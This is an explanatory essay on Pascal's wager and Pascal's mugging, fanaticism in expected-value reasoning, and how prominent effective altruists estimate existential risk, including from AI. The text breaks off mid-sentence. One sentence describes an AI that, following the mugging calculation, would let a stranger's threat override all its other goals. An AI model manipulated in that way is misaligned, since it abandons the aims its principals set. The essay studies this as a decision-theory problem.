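# Do leading effective altruists reject Pascalian reasoning, and how large are the existential risks they estimate?

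## Expected value, Pascal's mugging and existential risk

Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of the movement's best-known figures count preventing human extinction, including from artificial intelligence, among their highest priorities. Critics often call this a Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous stake. Defenders often reply that the probability is far from tiny.

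### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action can lead to n outcomes, with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay in an online textbook on utilitarianism, has a convenient example. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expected value of A is one life, and that of B is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest expected value, so it favours B, even though B will probably achieve nothing. (Philosophers often write "expected utility", where utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. The arithmetic is the same.)

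### From the wager to the mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, was among the first people to reason this way, and he did it about God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, the usual reconstruction gives a person two options, to wager for God or against. Wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists. The other three combinations have finite values, f₁, f₂ and f₃. With p as the probability that God exists,

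EV(wager for) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

EV(wager against) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite

The verdict is the same whether p is one in two or one in a trillion, as long as p is above zero.

Several classic objections to Pascal's wager concern its infinite reward. Some philosophers doubt that infinite value makes sense. Others point out that rival gods could also offer infinite rewards; Diderot remarked in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". A more technical objection is that the argument recommends everything equally. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected value is the same as if you simply believed, because half of infinity is still infinity. Going out for a hamburger has the same expected value too, provided there is some chance that you end up a believer anyway.

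Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the discussion site LessWrong, described a version of Pascal's wager with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that.

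Yudkowsky was worried about formal versions of Occam's razor, which give a hypothesis a lower probability when the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. Because 3↑↑↑↑3 can be described in a few symbols, the number of threatened lives can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks, making their product enormous. A person would dismiss the stranger, but an AI that acted on this calculation would let the threat override all its other goals. Yudkowsky had no solution, but wrote "I'd sooner question my grasp of “rationality” than give five dollars" to such a mugger. He later objected to anyone defending work on existential risk with this kind of reasoning.

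In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger accosts Pascal in a dark alley, discovers that he has forgotten his gun, and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, the mugger will pay him back a multiple of that tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger promises 2,000 times the money. This first attempt fails because Pascal reasonably thinks that the probability of payment falls as the promised sum rises. He considers the mugger much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

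The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite quantity of happiness. Pascal gives the powers a probability of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). Asked how likely it is that the mugger has the powers and will also use them to honour any promise, however extravagant, he says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). That is the fatal concession, because it fixes the probability before the mugger has named the reward. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal break even, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

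10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ days − 1 day = 99 days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics. He tries to get out of the deal by saying he has doubts about infinite values, but the mugger replies that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet.

This is why the mugging is harder to dismiss than the wager. Someone who finds infinite value unintelligible cannot make the same objection to 10¹⁸ days. The coin-toss objection also fails, because half the chance of a finite reward is worth half as much, so paying outright is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to pay. There are still rival possibilities, such as a prankster who rewards only those who refuse, but they would have to cancel the mugger's offer exactly. That is easy to argue when the rewards are infinite and all seem the same size, but when they are finite, any small difference in probability is multiplied by the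 vast number and determines whether to pay.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many-gods objection, which they regard as consistent with classical decision theory. The other replies all give up something that Pascal granted. They insist that the probability of the mugger delivering always shrinks at least as fast as the promised reward grows, cap the value of any outcome, or stop maximising expected value when probabilities get small enough.

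### Fanaticism

Someone who maximises expected value, with no ceiling on value, is committed to what decision theorists call fanaticism. This is the thesis that for any probability p above zero and any finite amount of value u, there is some larger finite amount U such that a chance p of getting U (and otherwise nothing) is better than getting u for certain. For example, alongside A and B, a Charity Z might have a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected value is again 10 lives, so someone who maximises expected value would choose it over saving one person for certain, which many people find absurd.

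Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. *Tiny probabilities of great value* recounts a case in which you have one year to live and the devil offers you a trade that gives you ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. This looks like a good trade. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1%. After ten trades, you have a better than 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000, your chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹, so you have traded a certain year of life for almost certain death. Each trade relies only on the idea that a big enough gain can make up for a tiny loss of probability, and chaining the trades together relies only on transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Avoiding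 fanaticism requires giving up one of these two principles.

One of the further derivations assumes two principles. The first is that uncertainty about distant places we cannot affect should make no difference to what we ought to do here. The second is stochastic dominance, roughly the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. These arguments are not decisive, because the two principles contradict each other if the first covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

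Fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small. A person can reject it and still prefer Charity B at 1%, or insure against one-in-a-million accidents. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, counts such insurance as routine prudence, though people disagree about which probabilities are small enough to be Pascalian. The case for reducing existential risk therefore depends on fanaticism only if the probabilities involved are extremely small.

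### Existential risk and three different probabilities

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*). Besides extinction, the term covers a civilisation that survives but stagnates permanently or locks itself into a dismal state.

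Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated what such a catastrophe would cost. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom goes further and considers a future of 10⁵² lives, most of them minds running on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom argues, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred billion times a billion lives. (The paper's own figures in fact give a larger product, 10³⁰ lives.)

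*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) makes explicit the resemblance between passages like this and the mugging in the alley. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a lethal plague, and that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine factory's lights on. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the story about the pint one in a million if the plague is real. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so with ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint has an expected value of ten lives. Pascal then objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the expected value to a tenth of a life, but he still buys the pint.

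But in the same paper, Bostrom also reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. The figures are consistent because they measure different things, and "tiny" may refer to any of three probabilities.

The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nothing more is done. For AI, people often call it p(doom). The difference-making probability is the probability that a given action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. It cannot exceed the baseline risk and is usually far below it, since most individual actions change nothing. The value of averting a catastrophe also depends on the probability that the future, if we reach it, is astronomically large.

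Take an invented case. The baseline risk is 20%. A donor can fund a project which, if the catastrophe is on its way, has a 1 in 20 million chance of stopping it. The difference-making probability is 0.2 × 1/20,000,000, or one in 100 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that survival leads to a future of 10¹⁶ lives, and that otherwise only the 8 billion people alive today are at stake. The two parts of the donation's expected value come to roughly:

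| What the donation might save | Calculation | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 10⁻⁸ × 8 billion | 80 |
| An astronomically large future | 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁴ × 10¹⁶ | 10,000 |

Defenders cannot rule out a Pascal's wager just by citing a 20% risk, because the donor is acting on a chance of one in 100 million. A critic can correctly add that over 99% of the expected value comes from a branch with a probability of one in a trillion, but this does not show that the case for donating needs that branch. The 80 lives remain even if one ignores the long future, and whether they justify the donation depends on its cost and what else the money could do. With other numbers, the balance would be quite different.

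In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that a high chance of catastrophe doesn't imply a high chance of being able to prevent it. In Thornley's example, a divine coin toss has a 50% chance of sending everyone to hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The high chance of hell gives you no reason to believe him. Thornley nonetheless thinks that people who work on AI safety have a good enough chance of making a difference that their work isn't a Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* also notes that people sometimes apply the label to anything with very high stakes, whatever the probability.

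### Who counts as a leading effective altruist

Effective altruism has no membership list, so the most workable way to identify its leaders is by role. Founders such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosophers who set up the Centre for Effective Altruism, clearly qualify. So do people who have run its main organisations, such as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Philosophers whose work is central to the movement, including Peter Singer, Hilary Greaves and Bostrom, also qualify, as do large funders such as Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn.

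Self-description would be a worse guide. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's major donors. The blogger Matt complained in a 2025 essay that people who had happily used the label began to call themselves "EA adjacent" after the collapse. Some did so for other reasons, such as disagreements with the movement about AI.

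Yudkowsky is mentioned in nearly every argument about Pascal's mugging, but he belongs to the rationalist community that formed around LessWrong. That community shares many people and ideas with effective altruism, though some of its members would not call themselves effective altruists. His views on tiny probabilities matter to the debate because he named the problem, but they are weak evidence of what effective altruism's own leaders believe.

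## Effective altruists who reject reasoning from tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky has rejected this reasoning more bluntly than anyone else in the debate. Karnofsky, who is much more clearly a leader of effective altruism, has given a mathematical argument for distrusting the estimates it relies on. Many others say only that the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, which they could believe whether they accept Pascalian reasoning, reject it or have no opinion about it.

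### Yudkowsky's disavowal

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (18 March 2009), Yudkowsky complained that when people hear that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them) might add a thousand years to a life, they often ask whether that is a form of Pascal's wager. He argued that the wager fails because the Christian God has a tiny probability and rival gods with equally tiny probabilities offer opposite payoffs for the same action, not because the payoff is large. In his view, people who hear of a big payoff assume that these other flaws are present too, without checking.

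He went further in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013), writing that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. His reason was largely practical. He thought anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail.

His main example comes from nuclear physics. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a fission chain reaction might make nuclear weapons possible, tried to get Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant about ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it.

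Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's mistake was the ten per cent estimate itself, although the episode looks like a success for multiplying a low probability by a high stake. Nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction unlikely. Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said "one in ten thousand" and gone back to work.

Yudkowsky's rule is that people shouldn't act on tiny probabilities multiplied by huge payoffs, and also shouldn't argue probabilities down until they are tiny. One common way to do the latter is to list every step that has to go right and leave out the alternative routes to the same result. Another is to judge Szilard only as one of the "people who think the fate of the world depends on them" and ignore what he says about neutrons. Someone who adopts only the first part of the rule can dismiss any emergency this way, which is why Yudkowsky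 considers being half-rational worse.

He gave no exact cut-off in the post. In what appears to be his own comment beneath it, he wrote that he would usually leave a one-time chance of 0.1% out of his calculations, but that 10% is much too high to leave out of a major strategic decision. He also exempted small contributions to big projects, since one more dollar can only add a tiny probability of success.

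### Are the real stakes too small to cause trouble?

Yudkowsky gave two arguments that people who work on existential risk don't need Pascalian reasoning. The more technical one, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), concerns the size of the stakes. On the version of Occam's razor that worried him in 2007, a hypothesis that takes n bits to specify gets a prior probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves it. Suppose a stranger promises to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰, or about 2³³²) by magic. A full description of the stranger's powers, his motives and the universe he comes from plausibly takes more than 332 bits. If so, the prior probability that he can keep his promise is less than about one in a googol, and the expected value is small.

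To outweigh the penalty, the stranger has to promise something like a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by a googol zeroes but takes only a few words to describe. Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's version of the mugging missed the problem he had in mind, because Bostrom's mugger offers only 10¹⁸ days of happiness, and Yudkowsky was willing to put the chance that a random person has the power to grant them below 1 in 10¹⁸.

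The stakes in existential risk are on the manageable side of this line. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, or roughly 2²⁶⁶, and Yudkowsky uses the same number as a very loose estimate of how many centuries of life a successful future might contain. He argued that ordinary hypotheses about a universe of this size shouldn't produce the runaway sums that the mugger's claim does.

This argument explains why a stranger can't control someone's decisions just by naming a bigger number, but it doesn't rule out every long shot. A penalty of about 100 bits gives a scheme a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If success would secure 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the scheme's expected value is still about 10⁵⁰ centuries, and someone who maximises expected value would have to choose it over any ordinary good deed.

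For larger stakes, Yudkowsky considered a "leverage penalty", which he took from the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can be able to decide the fate of N others, so the prior probability that you are one of them should shrink in proportion to N. Under this penalty, a mugger gains nothing by promising more lives.

The obvious danger is that no evidence could change your mind. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the mugger tears open the sky and his listener still refuses to pay, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one against. A physicist who reasoned the same way would have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

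Yudkowsky found a partial way out. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. With N lives on offer, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and the expected value of paying is

(10⁹ / N) × N = 10⁹ lives

So you pay once you have seen the evidence, whatever the value of N. The leverage penalty doesn't defeat the case for work on existential risk either. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and if 10⁸⁰ centuries of life depend on them, the prior probability of being in such a privileged position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. But 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and human eyes take in about a megabit per second, so looking around and finding yourself on Earth gives you more than enough evidence.

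Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this. He felt uneasy about someone who hands over five dollars while assigning the mugger's story a probability of practically zero. He also admitted that his own reaction was inconsistent. He would refuse to pay before seeing any evidence but would take the mugger seriously if the sky opened, and that implies a prior probability high enough to justify paying now. He argued in his defence that people with limited computing power can't work out all the implications of their beliefs, so they may revise a prior when they see astonishing evidence without having to revise it when asked to imagine that evidence. He called the proposal "weak even by my standards", and he was always more confident in refusing to pay than in any theory that justified refusing.

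### Better chances of the same prize

Yudkowsky's other argument, which is simpler and matters more in practice, is that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, something else should have a larger chance of an equally huge effect. People who live just before the arrival of smarter-than-human AI should expect a "smorgasbord of opportunities" to influence the long-term future. If one project has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving the world, they can ignore another with a one-in-a-billion chance.

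This follows from ordinary expected value without any rule against small probabilities, so even a fanatic could agree with it. But for the same reason, it doesn't help us choose when all the chances are tiny. Yudkowsky also wrote that you "cannot justifiably trade off" tiny improvements in existential risk against efforts that don't bring about a good intergalactic future. The sentence is ambiguous, but he seems to mean that even a tiny improvement would outrank ordinary charity. If so, he disclaims Pascalian reasoning because he expects never to need it, and he hasn't shown what would be wrong with it if he did.

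In a LessWrong discussion around the same time, he also objected that it is "logically rude" to claim to win an argument however small the probability is, because whoever does this no longer has to care about the evidence. If a safety project would be worth funding at 10%, at one in a million and at one in a quadrillion, its supporters have no reason to find out which probability is right. This objection is to the reasoning itself, so it would still apply if every option were a long shot.

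### Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment

Karnofsky came to the subject through charity evaluation at GiveWell, which often saw estimates of a donation's benefits that rested on a chain of guesses. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), he argued that donors should combine such an estimate with what they already know about how much good donations usually do. He cross-posted the piece to LessWrong as a possible "solution" to Pascal's mugging.

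A blog post from the same month, *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), explains the idea with restaurant reviews. Three glowing reviews shouldn't move you far from your starting assumption that a restaurant is about average, but hundreds should.

The formula is a standard result in Bayesian statistics. Suppose the true values of charities follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. You then get an estimate X of one charity's value, and the error in that estimate is also normally distributed, with standard deviation s. Your best guess should be

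adjusted value = (μ/σ² + X/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the less certain of the two counts for less. Now set the prior mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, and suppose that the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, so that s = X. Then

adjusted value = (X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

The adjusted value is highest at X = 1, and after that, bolder claims count for less. The difference from an estimate whose error stays the same size is dramatic:

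| Estimate X | Adjusted value if the error is always 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

An estimate that a charity is worth "1,000, give or take 1,000" is almost as consistent with an average charity as with a wonderful one, so our judgment of the charity should depend mainly on the prior. On this view, the mugger's mistake is to claim an enormous benefit with no more evidence than he would have for a small one. Pascal should value the offer about as much as any other stranger's.

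Karnofsky said in the discussion that followed that he did not object to maximising expected value in principle, only to taking explicit estimates of it literally. One reader's summary, *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates*, describes his argument as a general defence of resisting conclusions that seem intuitively wrong and rest on thin evidence.

How well the defence works depends on its assumptions. The adjusted value of a bold claim shrinks only because the error is assumed to grow as fast as the estimate. If the error grew only with the square root of X, the adjusted value would be X/(X + 1), which rises towards 1. If it grew more slowly still, a big enough promise would again outweigh everything else. The defence also assumes a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. The probability of a charity being at least ten standard deviations above the mean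 is about 10⁻²³. Critics on LessWrong objected that the priors that cause Pascal's mugging have much fatter tails, since laws of physics that permit gigantic payoffs are hardly more complicated than laws that don't. Karnofsky replied that his conceptual point didn't depend on a normal distribution, but the formula doesn't apply without one.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Russell (2022) considers a similar question. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and they discuss how much this would help him plan for future muggers.

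Karnofsky's organisation also defended a less formal kind of caution called "cluster thinking", in which people weigh several separate lines of argument and don't let any one of them settle the matter. They should hesitate more when the reasoning behind an action is less certain, even if the final number is the same. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects adjusting a shaky probability downwards and then always acting on the resulting expected value, because this treats a well-understood 50% chance and a 50% guess as equivalent.

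### Does the adjustment defeat existential risk charities?

Many readers took Karnofsky to be arguing that donors should ignore existential risk. A reply on LessWrong, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, argued that his reasoning didn't justify that conclusion. According to Karnofsky's summary, its main argument was that his priors implied extremely low probabilities for certain events, and that nobody had good enough reasons to be so confident those events wouldn't happen.

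Karnofsky answered that he agreed with the title and always had. He said the adjustment rules out only charities that rely on the size of the stakes without making a convincing case that they can make a difference. A charity with a good case for its likely impact could still deserve support. He and his critics might disagree about how strong that case had to be, and about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, had made one.

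He also denied that his prior made any particular event nearly impossible, because it concerned the relative value of actions. Suppose one action has an estimated 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. The person who made the estimates may have overstated the tiny chance. They may also have understated the good that comes from saving one life, since the person saved can help others, who can help others in turn, with some small chance of an enormous effect. If so, the gap between the two actions is much smaller than estimated.

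He also defended assigning very low probabilities, arguing that evidence can quickly overturn them. If someone is about to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, you must give some numbers a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. Yet when the person tells you which number came up, you believe it at once.

Karnofsky had said that many LessWrong readers thought Pascal's-mugging arguments were enough to show that a donation was outstanding. Yudkowsky asked "Who?" and pointed out that he had invented the term for something he considered a fallacy. Both rejected such arguments in principle, but they disagreed about whether MIRI's work had a decent chance of success.

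Karnofsky's later career fits this reading. In 2012 he declined to recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded, and estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He had changed his mind about the evidence on AI, which didn't require him to drop his objection to Pascalian arguments.

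### Rejecting the reasoning and denying the need for it

Most public statements by leading effective altruists are about the size of the risks. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) treats a risk of around 1% from engineered pandemics as a serious reason to act. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, answered the Pascal's mugging objection in its 2022 profile of AI risk by saying that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny.

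None of this commits them to rejecting Pascalian reasoning. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and also that a one-in-a-trillion chance would be reason enough to act. MacAskill addresses that possibility more directly in his paper with Greaves than in his book.

Another common defence compares existential risk to politics. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, points out that people vote and campaign despite having only a minute chance of changing the result, and the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes the same comparison. If anything, this defends acting on small probabilities, provided they aren't absurdly small. Lewis likewise argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that someone who puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 isn't falling for Pascal's wager by working on it. A lower probability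 makes the work proportionally less promising, but not absurd. Lewis would therefore act on some probabilities that Yudkowsky would apparently ignore.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* combines the two positions. It says that people who work on AI safety usually cite risks of 10% or more, and never one in a sextillion (10⁻²¹). It also gives reasons to distrust anyone who did argue from odds that small. People are very bad at thinking about such numbers, and anyone who counts possibilities that remote must also count innumerable others. Delaying a stranger on his way home might lead him and his wife to conceive a different child, who becomes the wisest person in history. Human extinction might even be good, because something happier would evolve afterwards. Nobody can list all these possibilities, let alone weigh them, so the calculation gives no usable advice. This objection rests on the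 limits of our knowledge, so it would not apply to someone who somehow knew that the one-in-a-sextillion chance was real and that nothing else offset it.

### If survival itself is a long shot

In 2013 Yudkowsky could easily reject reasoning from tiny probabilities, because he thought that work on AI had a serious chance of success. By 2022 he no longer thought so. On 1 April that year he wrote in a LessWrong essay that humanity would almost certainly not survive and should try to "die with dignity". Some readers hoped it was an April Fools' joke, but Yudkowsky endorsed a comment explaining that the pessimism was serious and only the title and the last question and answer were jokes.

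He proposed measuring dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles a very small chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, whether the chance goes from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million. In expected value, the first improvement is 10,000 times as large. One reader suspected that the measure was a way to justify continuing to work on the problem when the chance of success was close to zero.

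Other readers noticed the tension with Yudkowsky's earlier view. One argued that at some point the chance of success becomes too small to act on, and suggested a threshold. People could ignore events so unlikely that they would expect to see fewer than one as extreme in a lifetime, for private decisions, or in the history of humanity, for altruistic ones. The reader guessed that the threshold for something on the scale of AI alignment was about 1 in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if Yudkowsky thought the chance of success was still above 1%.

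The objector argued that people have little experience of rare events, tend to overrate the ones brought to their attention, and are bad at judging enormous values. Even with perfect numbers, the objector found it dubious to sacrifice nearly everything in the likely case for the sake of an unlikely one. The objector also calculated that, ignoring future generations, spending $10 billion to cut the chance of 10 billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 would save a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. By the objector's reckoning, the Against Malaria Foundation saves lives more cheaply.

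The main reply was that Yudkowsky's rule is for comparing ways of saving the long-term future with one another. Under the rule, people should choose a one-in-a-thousand chance over a one-in-a-million chance, but it isn't a reason to give up when the best chance is poor. On this view, a lifetime's hard work obviously wouldn't be worth doing if it raised the odds of survival only from one in 10 to the power of a googol to five times that, but a 1 in 100 chance is far too high to justify giving up.

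That leaves a huge gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 to the power of a googol, which includes the objector's 1 in 1,000. The reply gave no reason to keep going at 1 in 1,000 and no point at which to stop. But it was right that Yudkowsky's 2013 rule doesn't require anyone to stop trying just because the odds are bad.

Another reader objected that if humanity has so little chance of surviving AI and a much better chance against other threats, Yudkowsky's own advice to look for larger probabilities seems to imply working on those threats instead. But humanity has to survive all of them. Suppose the chance of surviving AI is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of surviving everything else is 90%. Removing every other risk would raise the overall chance of survival by 1 in 10,000. Raising the chance of surviving AI from 1 to 2 in 1,000 would raise it by 9 in 10,000. A pessimistic forecast doesn't settle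 which work is better, because that depends on how much an effort can change each probability.

Yudkowsky still refused to bet everything on a long shot. In his 2022 essay, he described someone whose clever plan will almost certainly fail, but who reasons that we will all die unless it works, so we may as well assume it will. He rejected this even as an argument from expected value. He argued that people who make one comfortable assumption go on to make more, and are soon planning for a situation that has almost nothing to do with the real one. He preferred to stay realistic and be ready to take advantage of unexpected good news. He was also trying a little less hard than before. He wrote that he had worked hardest when the odds of survival seemed closer to even, because effort made the most difference then.

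In 2024 MIRI announced that it was now putting policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research, to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected this to be difficult, but thought it "the most viable path".

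## Effective altruists who accept such reasoning or leave it open

Bostrom wrote the best-known calculation in which a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than millions of lives. He also wrote the dialogue in which the same kind of calculation leads Pascal to hand over his wallet. Few prominent effective altruists have said that they would always follow expected value, but several have declined to rule it out. Philosophers close to the movement disagree about whether anyone can rule it out without accepting something worse.

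### Bostrom's arithmetic and his mugger

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should care much more about whether humanity ever settles space than about how soon. He reasoned that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by over ten million years. One percentage point isn't a Pascalian probability, but in his 2013 paper he used the same arithmetic to value a cut of one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives.

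When lives are multiplied by probabilities, no probability is too small to count. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, cutting existential risk by 10⁻¹² is worth 10,000 lives, and cutting it by 10⁻¹⁶ is worth one. On Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, with a 1% chance of being right, even a cut of 10⁻⁵⁰ is worth a life. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) sees a "decidedly fanatical tinge" in the case for putting the long-term future first, and gives Bostrom's passage as the example. Tarsney reads it as saying that we should give up enormous goods for a change in probability of perhaps 10⁻³⁰, and thinks people who dislike fanaticism in thought experiments will dislike it just as much here.

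Yet Bostrom's mugging dialogue, published four years earlier, makes this reasoning look ridiculous. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* calls the dialogue a "compelling reductio ad absurdum" of fanatical conclusions about a person's own good. Wilkinson also lists Bostrom among the philosophers who reject fanaticism in ethics, apparently because they find it so counterintuitive.

The two papers don't strictly contradict each other. The mugger offers Pascal more happiness for himself, and there may be a limit to how good one life can be. It is harder to believe that the ten-billionth person saved matters less than the first. Bostrom also reported much larger estimates of total existential risk, so he may have used the tiny numbers only to illustrate how high the stakes are. But the passage sets no lower limit on the probabilities worth acting on, and a reader who takes it literally has no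 basis for refusing the mugger.

### Greaves and MacAskill's tentative verdict

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede that any given action against extinction is very unlikely to make a significant difference, and that the usual argument for such actions is that the difference might be enormous. They think most of their simplifying assumptions are dispensable, and argue that their conclusion still holds if we are averse to risk, give priority to the worse off or adopt a different population ethics. However, they single out the treatment of very small probabilities as an assumption that "may be essential".

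Their example is a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. They say that intuitively it is at least permissible to save the thousand. They call this "one of the most plausible ways" in which the case for strong longtermism could fail.

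They mainly reply that the alternatives to fanaticism may have unacceptable drawbacks, though they think research on those alternatives is too young to settle the matter. They add that a whole society's chance of making a difference is well above the risks that people sensibly guard against every day, but admit that an individual donor's chance may be "problematically small". Where their intuitions about society conflict with their intuitions about tiny probabilities, they trust those about society. They "tentatively conclude" that fanaticism doesn't undermine their argument.

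Someone who is sure that fanaticism is false can accept only the reply about society, which applies to governments and large funders but may not extend to a person giving $10,000. Someone who accepts fanaticism doesn't need that reply. Greaves and MacAskill lean towards expected value in both cases without claiming to have shown that it is right, whereas Yudkowsky disavows Pascalian reasoning outright.

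### Giving up 1% at a time

The cost that worries them comes from an argument by Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Nick Beckstead had run the charitable fund financed by FTX until the exchange collapsed, and Teruji Thomas worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that Greaves directed. Their paper opens with the devil's trades, in which a dying person repeatedly accepts a 0.1% lower chance of a prize ten times as large. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, uses steeper steps. Each one multiplies the chance of winning by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten, so after n steps

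chance of winning = 0.99ⁿ

prize = 10ⁿ lives

| Steps | Chance of winning | Lives if you win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 0.66% | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 4.3 in 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2,000 | 1.9 in a billion | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

Each step multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.9 and looks like a good trade on its own. After 2,000 steps, you have exchanged a certain rescue for a chance of about 2 in a billion. After 6,000, the chance is below one in 10²⁶.

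Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles has to accept one of three things:

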